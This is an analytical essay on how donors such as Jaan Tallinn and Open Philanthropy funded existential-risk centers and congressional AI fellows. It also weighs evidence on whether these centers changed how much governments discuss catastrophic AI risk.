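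According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump was describing superintelligence as a race that America had to win. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

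Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and hopes that some Republicans would support it. FLI had called for immediate limits on the practice on 28 September, according to its *Media room*. Casar took up the slogan "Ban RSI" in early November, a day after METR published its estimate, so METR's figures may have influenced him more than FLI's call did. The term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the September bill, without a definition. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

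## Who paid for this work, and whom did it represent?

A handful of people who had made fortunes in technology paid for much of the centers' work in London, Brussels and Washington. Governments paid for a few pieces of work, such as Finland's report on diplomacy, but officials usually got the advice for free.

### A short list of donors

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had given FHI more than $14 million by December 2021, according to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024). By then it had also granted $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and $196 million for potential risks from AI, though some of the AI money had little to do with human survival. It was a major funder of all three organizers of the 2018 Wilton Park meeting on biological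 threats: FHI, the Johns Hopkins center and the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

FLI began with $10 million from Elon Musk. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth about $665 million, making it by far the richest of the centers. The European Commission proposed the AI Act the same year, so FLI could follow three years of negotiations without having to raise money for it.

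Jaan Tallinn gives smaller sums to many more groups, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose assessors advise him and a few other donors on which grants to make. In early 2021 he gave $171,000 to the parliamentary group for future generations, according to the fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. That was more than the group had spent in the previous two years. By June 2022 the group had received over $250,000 through the fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

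The group's funding was less varied than its list of funders suggested. Its first report named four: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn gave money to at least three of them at some point. For instance, he gave the Long-Term Future Fund $675,000 in mid-2021, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021*, and another $1.4 million in the next round.

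In that round he also gave $885,000 to CLTR, a few months after it published *Future Proof*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the grant under CLTR's former name, Alpenglow. By June 2022, CLTR had received over $2.8 million from the fund, according to the EA Forum's entry on CLTR. In the 2026 round Tallinn's grants included $429,000 for CLTR, $552,000 for GovAI and $143,000 for the Simon Institute. The fund lists further sums for each separately. Nearly all this money is for general support, so outsiders can't match a grant to a particular briefing or report.

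Public registers show less about this funding than the donors' own websites do. The UK's register of all-party groups gives each benefit's source, purpose and approximate value, in bands of £1,500, as the entries in mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* illustrate. But Tallinn's 2021 gift went through a charity called Founders for Good, and an entry naming only that charity would not identify him. The EU's transparency register asks non-profits to name donors who supply more than a tenth of their budget in the latest financial year. A donor who endowed a group years ago can therefore be missing from its entry while the endowment still pays for its lobbying.

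### Tallinn's several roles

Tallinn co-founded CSER and FLI, has served on the EU and UN expert bodies on AI, and has funded most of the British groups that advised Parliament. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He was therefore funding policy advice while sitting on bodies that received such advice and holding a stake in a company that the resulting rules would affect.

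Disclosure rules covered some of these ties. The Commission required experts appointed in a personal capacity to declare their interests, and organizations with a seat to join the transparency register. Its membership list put Tallinn under Ambient Sound Investments, an investment firm, and did not mention his connection to either center. When the General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in 2025, it required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

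Tallinn has spoken openly about his investments and acknowledged that backing a safety-minded company also helps spread the technology. His grants are hard to explain as an attempt to protect his shares. In 2026 he gave $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the training of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for getting AI companies to inspect one another's security before they deploy new models.

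A subtler bias is still possible, since an investor in a company that prides itself on safety may sincerely favor rules that the company can easily meet. The centers shared founders and staff, and CSER, FLI, CLTR and GovAI also share a donor. Tallinn's published priorities guide the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, though the fund says its assessors may recommend groups outside those priorities, and its 2026 list includes the European Center for Not-For-Profit Law, a civil-liberties group.

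### Donor-funded fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for advanced AI, had one who came directly from OpenAI.

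This was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay such salaries. Senate rules require the supervising office to report who pays a fellow and how much, but that report would name Horizon, not necessarily the donor behind it. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted a stricter rule that would bar fellows from working on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest.

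*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) goes too far in describing the influence as covert, because Horizon published its fellows' names and backgrounds. The funders' ties to AI companies were harder to see. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy grants sat on Anthropic's board.

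Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no particular policy, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing them. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 stating that the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though they needn't hold any particular worldview. This is evidence that such people were preferred, but not that applicants had to pass a test of belief. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

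Congress has few technical experts, so others will provide the expertise. When the American Association for the Advancement of Science started a similar AI fellowship, five AI companies supplied about 35% of the money. Banning only philanthropic funding would have strengthened those companies' position. Permanent staff paid by Congress would address both problems, and Zwetsloot said he hoped for this too.

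It is much less clear what the fellows changed. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper from the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch, treats Heinrich's office as proof of a direct channel of influence, because the fellow arrived in 2022 and Schumer then chose Heinrich to help lead the Senate's work on AI. The order of events proves little, since Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019 and was an obvious choice. The Senate plan that followed in 2024 put research money first, which someone preoccupied with extinction would be unlikely to do.

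RAND is a better example of donor-funded influence. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity, which its president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. Matheny also became a trustee of Anthropic that September. In April, a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, said he had shared a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told colleagues in October that RAND's analysis had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. RAND told Politico that the grants did not affect its recommendations, that the plan was secret only because it was unfinished, and that Matheny had no financial interest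 in Anthropic. Those answers may all be true, but the staff who received the plan could not have weighed them without knowing about the grants.

### Whose values define the risk?

In the first version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) raised an objection that full disclosure would not have answered. Cremer worked at FHI and Kemp at CSER, so the criticism came from inside the field.

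The field's best-known books and papers define an existential catastrophe by the future value it destroys, and Cremer and Kemp trace that idea of value to three beliefs. Transhumanists hope that people will use technology to become something more than human. Total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, which favors creating vast numbers of happy beings. Strong longtermists think effects on the distant future should often decide what people do now. Under Bostrom's early definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years but never reached full technological development. Few people would put that outcome in the same class as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

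Fewer still seem to hold all three beliefs. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a broad group that includes total utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp accept that unpopular views may be correct. But they argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let one small group use its theory to decide which risks everyone else must run.

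These values then affect the advice. Cremer and Kemp note that *The Precipice* and *Future Proof* recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development, and they suspect this is because the field wants the technology to exist. They also worry about Bostrom's "vulnerable world" paper, which considers worldwide surveillance as a defense against a future invention that would let any small group destroy civilization. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers and then kept them. In the United States, fear of nuclear war left the president with sole authority to order a launch.

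They propose separating the science of extinction risk from the ethical question of what future is worth having. Governments would then submit recommendations to citizens' assemblies before acting on them. In these assemblies, a varied group of ordinary people hears evidence and deliberates.

Some critics in the effective altruism movement said the paper was too broad and offered too little argument. One complaint was that Bostrom had discussed surveillance only on the assumption that such an invention was likely, and had described at length how a despot could abuse it. Cremer answered that Bostrom's article appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and that how officials read it is what matters. Another objection was that future people can't attend an assembly or vote, so a purely democratic process might neglect those with the most at stake. This is a real difficulty,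 but experts who claim to speak for future people have no mandate from them either.

The strongest reply is that governments can reject the philosophy and still want to prevent extinction, which would kill everyone now alive. Cremer and Kemp themselves think most people would agree that extinction should be avoided. The policies that British ministers adopted, such as a longer planning horizon and better preparation for pandemics, make sense without any view about trillions of future beings. The objection is stronger when advisers rank dangers, since the ranking can depend on how much future people count. Cremer and Kemp also accused the field of ignoring the option of pausing or prohibiting the most advanced AI systems. That complaint is now out of date, because FLI has campaigned for such measures since 2023.

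Cremer and Kemp wrote that senior scholars had warned them the paper might cost them funding. Several funders, including staff at Open Philanthropy, said publicly that it would not. CSER's Beard and Hobson later made the paper the second chapter of their anthology. Still, researchers with so few possible employers and donors may censor themselves even if no donor wants them to.

Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch object that speculative calculations about an almost unlimited number of future people leave no room for considering present injustices, however serious. They also think such calculations favor short, simple stories of disaster. In their view, abuses of rights could weaken democracies until governments can no longer cooperate against any serious threat, and this route to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI. They offer no estimate for it, so their argument could also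 be called speculative, but a field that claims to study every route to collapse should examine this one.

### Did it serve the AI companies?

Loi and colleagues argue that long-term risk suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their business. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. This explains why a company might like talking about extinction, but it applies less well to laws, since a rule meant to prevent a future catastrophe can impose costs immediately.

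| Dispute | Centers and allies | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI in the EU Act, 2021–23 | FLI wanted duties on developers | Google and Microsoft wanted most duties to fall on their customers |
| US licensing of advanced AI, 2023 | RAND's president in favor, GovAI researchers open to it | OpenAI's chief executive in favor, an Anthropic co-founder against |
| UK model testing, 2023 | Outside tests that could delay a model | Voluntary access for testers |
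| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored it | OpenAI, Google and Meta against, Anthropic mildly favorable after amendments |
| Prohibiting superintelligence, 2025 | FLI led the call | No head of a leading company signed |

Licensing is the critics' strongest example. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench them. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Who is right depends on which models need a license. If compliance costs $5 million and every developer needs a license, a start-up with $10 million loses half its money, while the cost to a giant is negligible. If only models above a very high threshold need one, the start-up pays nothing until it tries to compete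 with the most advanced models, and then it faces the barrier Raji described.

Donors friendly with the companies may also have discouraged some kinds of campaigning. A comment on the EA Forum post *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA* cites the activist Holly Elmore, who wrote that many effective altruist institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence. That had changed somewhat by 2026, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, alongside $1 million from Tallinn.

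Companies spend far more on registered lobbying than these groups do. In the United States, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying for 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. In the EU's transparency register, digital companies and their trade associations were declaring about €151 million a year by late 2025, and the equivalent of about 890 full-time lobbyists. FLI has a little over 20 staff in total, across all countries and kinds of work.

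The gap looks smaller when grants are counted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round totaled $63.64 million, more than twice what Meta spent on federal lobbying. But the round also paid for longevity research, a project on animal communication and a mathematics conference. CLTR, GovAI, the Simon Institute, PauseAI Global and The Future Society, which works on AI governance, received at most about $4.2 million between them. Buterin's gift is the exception, because its original value would cover 25 years of Meta's federal lobbying.

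Lobbying registers also leave out election spending, in which the companies now support both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that wants stronger AI safeguards. Advocates of stricter rules gained an ally that has far more money than most of the centers and a commercial interest in the rules.

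## Did the centers change how much governments talk about catastrophic risk?

Advice can change what politicians discuss even if it doesn't change any law. One speech shows only that one person took up the subject, but a general rise in attention should be visible across thousands of speeches or documents, or in what large numbers of people believe.

### "Future generations" in Parliament

The secretariat of the parliamentary group for future generations tried to measure this itself by tracking how often speakers in parliamentary debates used the phrase "future generations". Its target for 2021 was four times the 2013 level. Brian and Hilton report that the count reached 3.6 times that level, and admit that the target was too ambitious.

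Parliament debates more in some years than in others, so the secretariat counted uses of "future generations" relative to uses of the word "and". Suppose speakers say "and" 10 million times in one year and 12 million times in the next, while uses of "future generations" rise from 500 to 900. The raw count rises by 80%, but the rate per million "and"s rises from 50 to 75, or by 50%.

The method corrects for the amount of talk but not for changes in topic. "Future generations" is a stock phrase in speeches on climate change and public debt, and the years in question included the school climate strikes, the 2019 law on net-zero emissions and heavy borrowing during Covid-19. The phrase also doesn't refer specifically to catastrophe, so MPs can use it without discussing risks such as pandemics.

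The timing also weakens the case that the group caused the increase, because the phrase was already spreading quickly before the group had paid staff. By mid-2020 the adjusted count was about 2.5 times its level when the group began in 2017, but it had risen only 40% since paid staff took over in March 2019. So it must have risen by nearly 80% in the previous 17 months, when students ran the group. Brexit crowded out many other topics in 2019, which may explain some of the slowdown.

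The group certainly caused some of the later rise. Lord Bird's bill had the phrase in its title, so every debate on it raised the count, including speeches by its opponents. The secretariat also helped to draft a speech Wera Hobhouse gave in May 2021, and the part that Brian and Hilton quote uses the phrase twice. That part also mentions nuclear proliferation, future technologies and pandemics, which the group wanted MPs to discuss. But the secretariat never managed to separate such cases from the general trend, and Brian and Hilton say only that the rise was partly due to their briefings.

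In the group's small 2021 survey of its contacts, 64% of respondents (about seven people) agreed that its work had made them more aware of future catastrophic risks.

### Existential risk in UN documents and speeches

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library, a very large collection of official documents, for mentions of existential risks, the subject the centers study. They found 97, of which 67 (69%) were about nuclear war. The other 30 covered everything else, including existential risk as a general category.

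Diplomats had been discussing nuclear war for decades before any of the centers existed, so the centers can hardly take credit for the 67 documents about it. With only 30 documents on other subjects, the UN seems to have barely discussed the rest of the centers' agenda by 2020. The study is a useful baseline because Guterres published *Our Common Agenda* in 2021 and governments put "existential risks" into the *Pact for the Future* in 2024. Repeating the search on later documents would probably find a large increase.

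The increase would be hard to interpret, though, because a search for "existential" finds speeches about islands threatened by rising seas and countries under invasion as well as speeches about engineered viruses. WHYY's *Dark skies*, a report on one annual gathering of world leaders, describes "existential threat" as a common expression in their speeches, in a year when climate change and war were the main worries.

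Two reviews of leaders' speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, give different impressions because they used different methods. UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023) reports that UN staff used AI to analyze what 178 leaders and ministers had said, and that the top concerns were climate, development and peace. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects only the passages on AI from the same debate. Many leaders mentioned AI, and some discussed existential risk. The UK and Israel wanted serious action, while Malta dismissed the worry. The post describes the support as surprisingly strong, and it was strong for a new subject, but the collected passages can't show how small a part of the debate AI was.

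A year later, according to Just Security, a US law and policy website, wars, humanitarian emergencies, climate change and development again dominated the week, although AI had also become a key topic. Researchers could measure the trend with the UN Speeches archive, which holds every General Debate speech since 1946 and is searchable by word and year. They would need to read the matches as well as count them, because a count alone would treat a mention by Malta the same as one by Britain.

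### AI in parliaments and national strategies

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers far more speeches than any of these. Of the 1,514,950 speeches it draws on, given in 33 parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, 19,411 (1.3%) were possibly about AI. The study is about AI and work, so it doesn't count warnings of extinction. But unless its search missed many relevant speeches, at most about one speech in 80 was about existential risk from AI, and the real share must be much smaller. The data start after ChatGPT came out, so they don't show how much legislators discussed AI before then.

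Counts like this depend on a long series of choices about search terms and categories, as the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* stresses. "Superintelligence" is probably the best search term for tracking the centers' concerns, because few people use it for anything else. In January 2026 the House of Lords discussed AI that might exceed or escape human control on at least three days, in debates on the 8th and 29th and at question time on the 26th (recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). That is a lot for a subject most peers would have thought eccentric in 2016, but a handful of occasions doesn't establish a trend.

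Some national AI strategies, by contrast, show little sign that the centers made governments talk more about catastrophic risk. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) rates strategies from African countries on their tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety. All of them present AI mainly as a route to development. Nigeria, for example, ties it to the ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Coverage of safety is uneven and mostly about near-term risks.

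The MIT AI Risk Initiative also used AI to classify official texts by the risks they cover, working with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank founded with a grant from Open Philanthropy. The researchers first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model to classify more than 950. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the most covered risks were failures of governance, attacks on AI systems, and lack of transparency. The least covered were the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human effort.

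Loss of control is in neither group, so it was at least not among the most neglected subjects. However, the documents were mostly American, federal and only proposed, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tended to mark risks as covered when they weren't.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the EA Forum, applies a stricter test to 21 AI policies by asking whether the text requires anyone to do anything. In nearly nine out of ten combinations of policy and risk, the policy either omitted the risk or mentioned it without any working provision. Almost none of the 21 covered monitoring for deceptive AI or coordination in a crisis. Coverage was better where an existing institution already knew how to handle the problem. That would help explain why the centers found it easier to get governments to mention a risk than to make someone responsible for it.

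### Where politicians get the idea

Attention may have grown for reasons other than the centers' work. One rough check is whom politicians quote. In a Commons debate on AI safety, recorded by Parallel Parliament, an MP who warned of extinction relied on Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the May 2023 statement by AI researchers and company heads. Hinton did not owe his fame to any center, but Russell's case is less clear because he has worked with FLI for years.

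Newer campaign groups also supply some of the material. ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A word count would correctly include the resulting speeches as attention to existential risk, but they would be poor evidence for the influence of FHI or CSER.

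*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, argues that people from effective altruism, longtermism and existential-risk research had merged into a single community. Its members share ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, technical research and prize competitions. If so, an idea from an Oxford seminar could reach a ministry without anyone submitting a brief. The study explains how the community sustains itself but doesn't measure how many officials the community persuaded.

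Someone at CSER gave a similar account in a comment on Brian and Hilton's report, saying that a "policy engagement network" of the parliamentary group, CLTR and academic centers had probably played a significant role in the UK government's interest in catastrophic risk. This seems more plausible than a single member's claim to credit, but the commenter also belongs to the network.

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology, for 30 to 80 minutes each, from late 2019 through 2020. Some were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the UN or the European Commission, and others came from civil society and companies. Many interviewees were skeptical of existing arrangements. A UN official who worked on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late", and several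 people thought governments would act only after a disaster.

Some people in government already took these dangers seriously before ChatGPT, and in some cases before Covid-19 had spread widely. It is unclear how common they were, because Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts and asked them to suggest others. That is a sensible way to reach senior officials, but it is likely to miss those who had never thought about the subject. They also interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's views had changed, or why.

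### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

More attention to catastrophe would be a mixed achievement if it drew attention away from the harm AI is already doing. For this reason, the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, notes that the question had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the complaint that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. Anyone making this argument has to show that the talk caused the investment and that the investment caused the neglect, and the paper questions both claims. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, which may then have made people worry more about extinction.

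Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a psychological version of the claim. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. In February, participants rated what AI was capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question conflated how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked about each separately. In June they asked all three questions.

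The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the existential-risk headlines, compared with the control group.

| Belief | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | +0.36 (May), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
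| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | −0.42 (May), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would be expected to produce three or four positive results.

May's drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction claim, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. The June p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small drop is still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely, at least among Americans. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

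This is good evidence about readers of headlines but much weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can give high scores to both bias and extinction without giving anything up, whereas a minister who spends the autumn preparing a summit on future models has less time for anything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, also cautions that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

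*Meeting the Coming Wave* offers a little evidence on whether warnings of extinction displaced discussion of present-day issues. Of the speeches possibly about AI, 5,317 (27%) concerned work, so legislators in 33 countries kept discussing at least one present-day issue when those warnings were most prominent. They might have discussed it more without the warnings, and some of the speeches were about opportunities for workers rather than harms.

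A second experiment used AI experts, who are closer to policy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned them to read either a warning about existential risk by Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that avoided the subject. It tested which arguments move experts, not whether such warnings distract from other problems. Nobody appears to have asked officials to divide a fixed budget after reading a briefing that covers existential risk or one that doesn't.

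### What outside evaluators found

None of these studies compares a government that the centers advised with a similar one that they did not, so none can show how much officials would have talked about catastrophic risk without the centers. An evaluator of a single organization could at least interview the officials involved, but the known reviews relied mostly on other evidence.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended the parliamentary group. According to its *Our approach to charity*, it usually spends about 20 days researching an organization that it ends up recommending, and considers its track record, team, plans, cost-effectiveness, need for money and any causes for concern. According to Giving What We Can, which runs a donation platform, Founders Pledge found that the group had shown a "concrete preliminary impact" on UK policymaking and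 had a clear plan for growth. Despite that plan, the group later closed for more than a year and a half.

Giving What We Can used to repeat this recommendation but stopped because it now recommends only charities backed by evaluators whose methods it has checked. It doesn't evaluate individual charities itself, so the change isn't a judgment on the group. Donors can still give to the group through the platform. The platform's page for the group still credits it with a Scottish commitment to appoint a commissioner, which the Scottish government has since abandoned.

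Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, was more open about the limits of the exercise. The review explored whether numerical estimates of impact were feasible, but didn't produce any. It found the parliamentary group promising and very cheap, at roughly $40,000 for 2020. Its listed sources were the group's own impact report, the group's website, a forum page about the group and an article on the Peter Principle, the idea that people get promoted until they reach a job they can't do. Brian and Hilton then quoted the review as an independent assessment, even though it drew on the group's own description of its work.

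Sempere was harsher about CSER in the same review. He skimmed the past work of the researchers on its website and judged that about 5 had done work that seemed valuable for the long-term future. He was uncertain about 4 and labeled 14 "unaligned or unproductive". Commenters called this almost unfairly subjective, and that seems fair. The grouping measures how closely CSER's staff shared one reader's priorities, and a civil servant might well have found the 14 more useful.

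To assess CSET, Sempere read seven pieces of testimony to Congress and a US government commission. He found them thoughtful, but it was unclear whether they had affected policy. Some of the testimony was also hard to attribute to CSET, since one witness had testified as an employee of OpenAI and another as a member of GovAI at FHI.

Independent reviews are rare, partly because they take so much work. In a forum discussion titled *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, one participant argued that a thorough evaluation would take a great deal of experts' time and might add little to what grant-makers already know. That may be true for a donor choosing between two grants. But grant-makers seldom publish their full reasoning, so a review could still help members of the public who want to know what privately funded advisers have achieved.

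British universities also report their research's effects outside academia to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that helps determine their research funding. Departments submit case studies, with sources who can confirm the claims, and panels of academics and outside users of research grade them. A case study about a center's policy work would have to meet a higher standard than a fundraising page, since an official might have to vouch for it. But the university writes the case study and chooses which successes to submit. The published grades normally cover all of a department's case studies together, so outsiders can't see how the panel judged any one claim.
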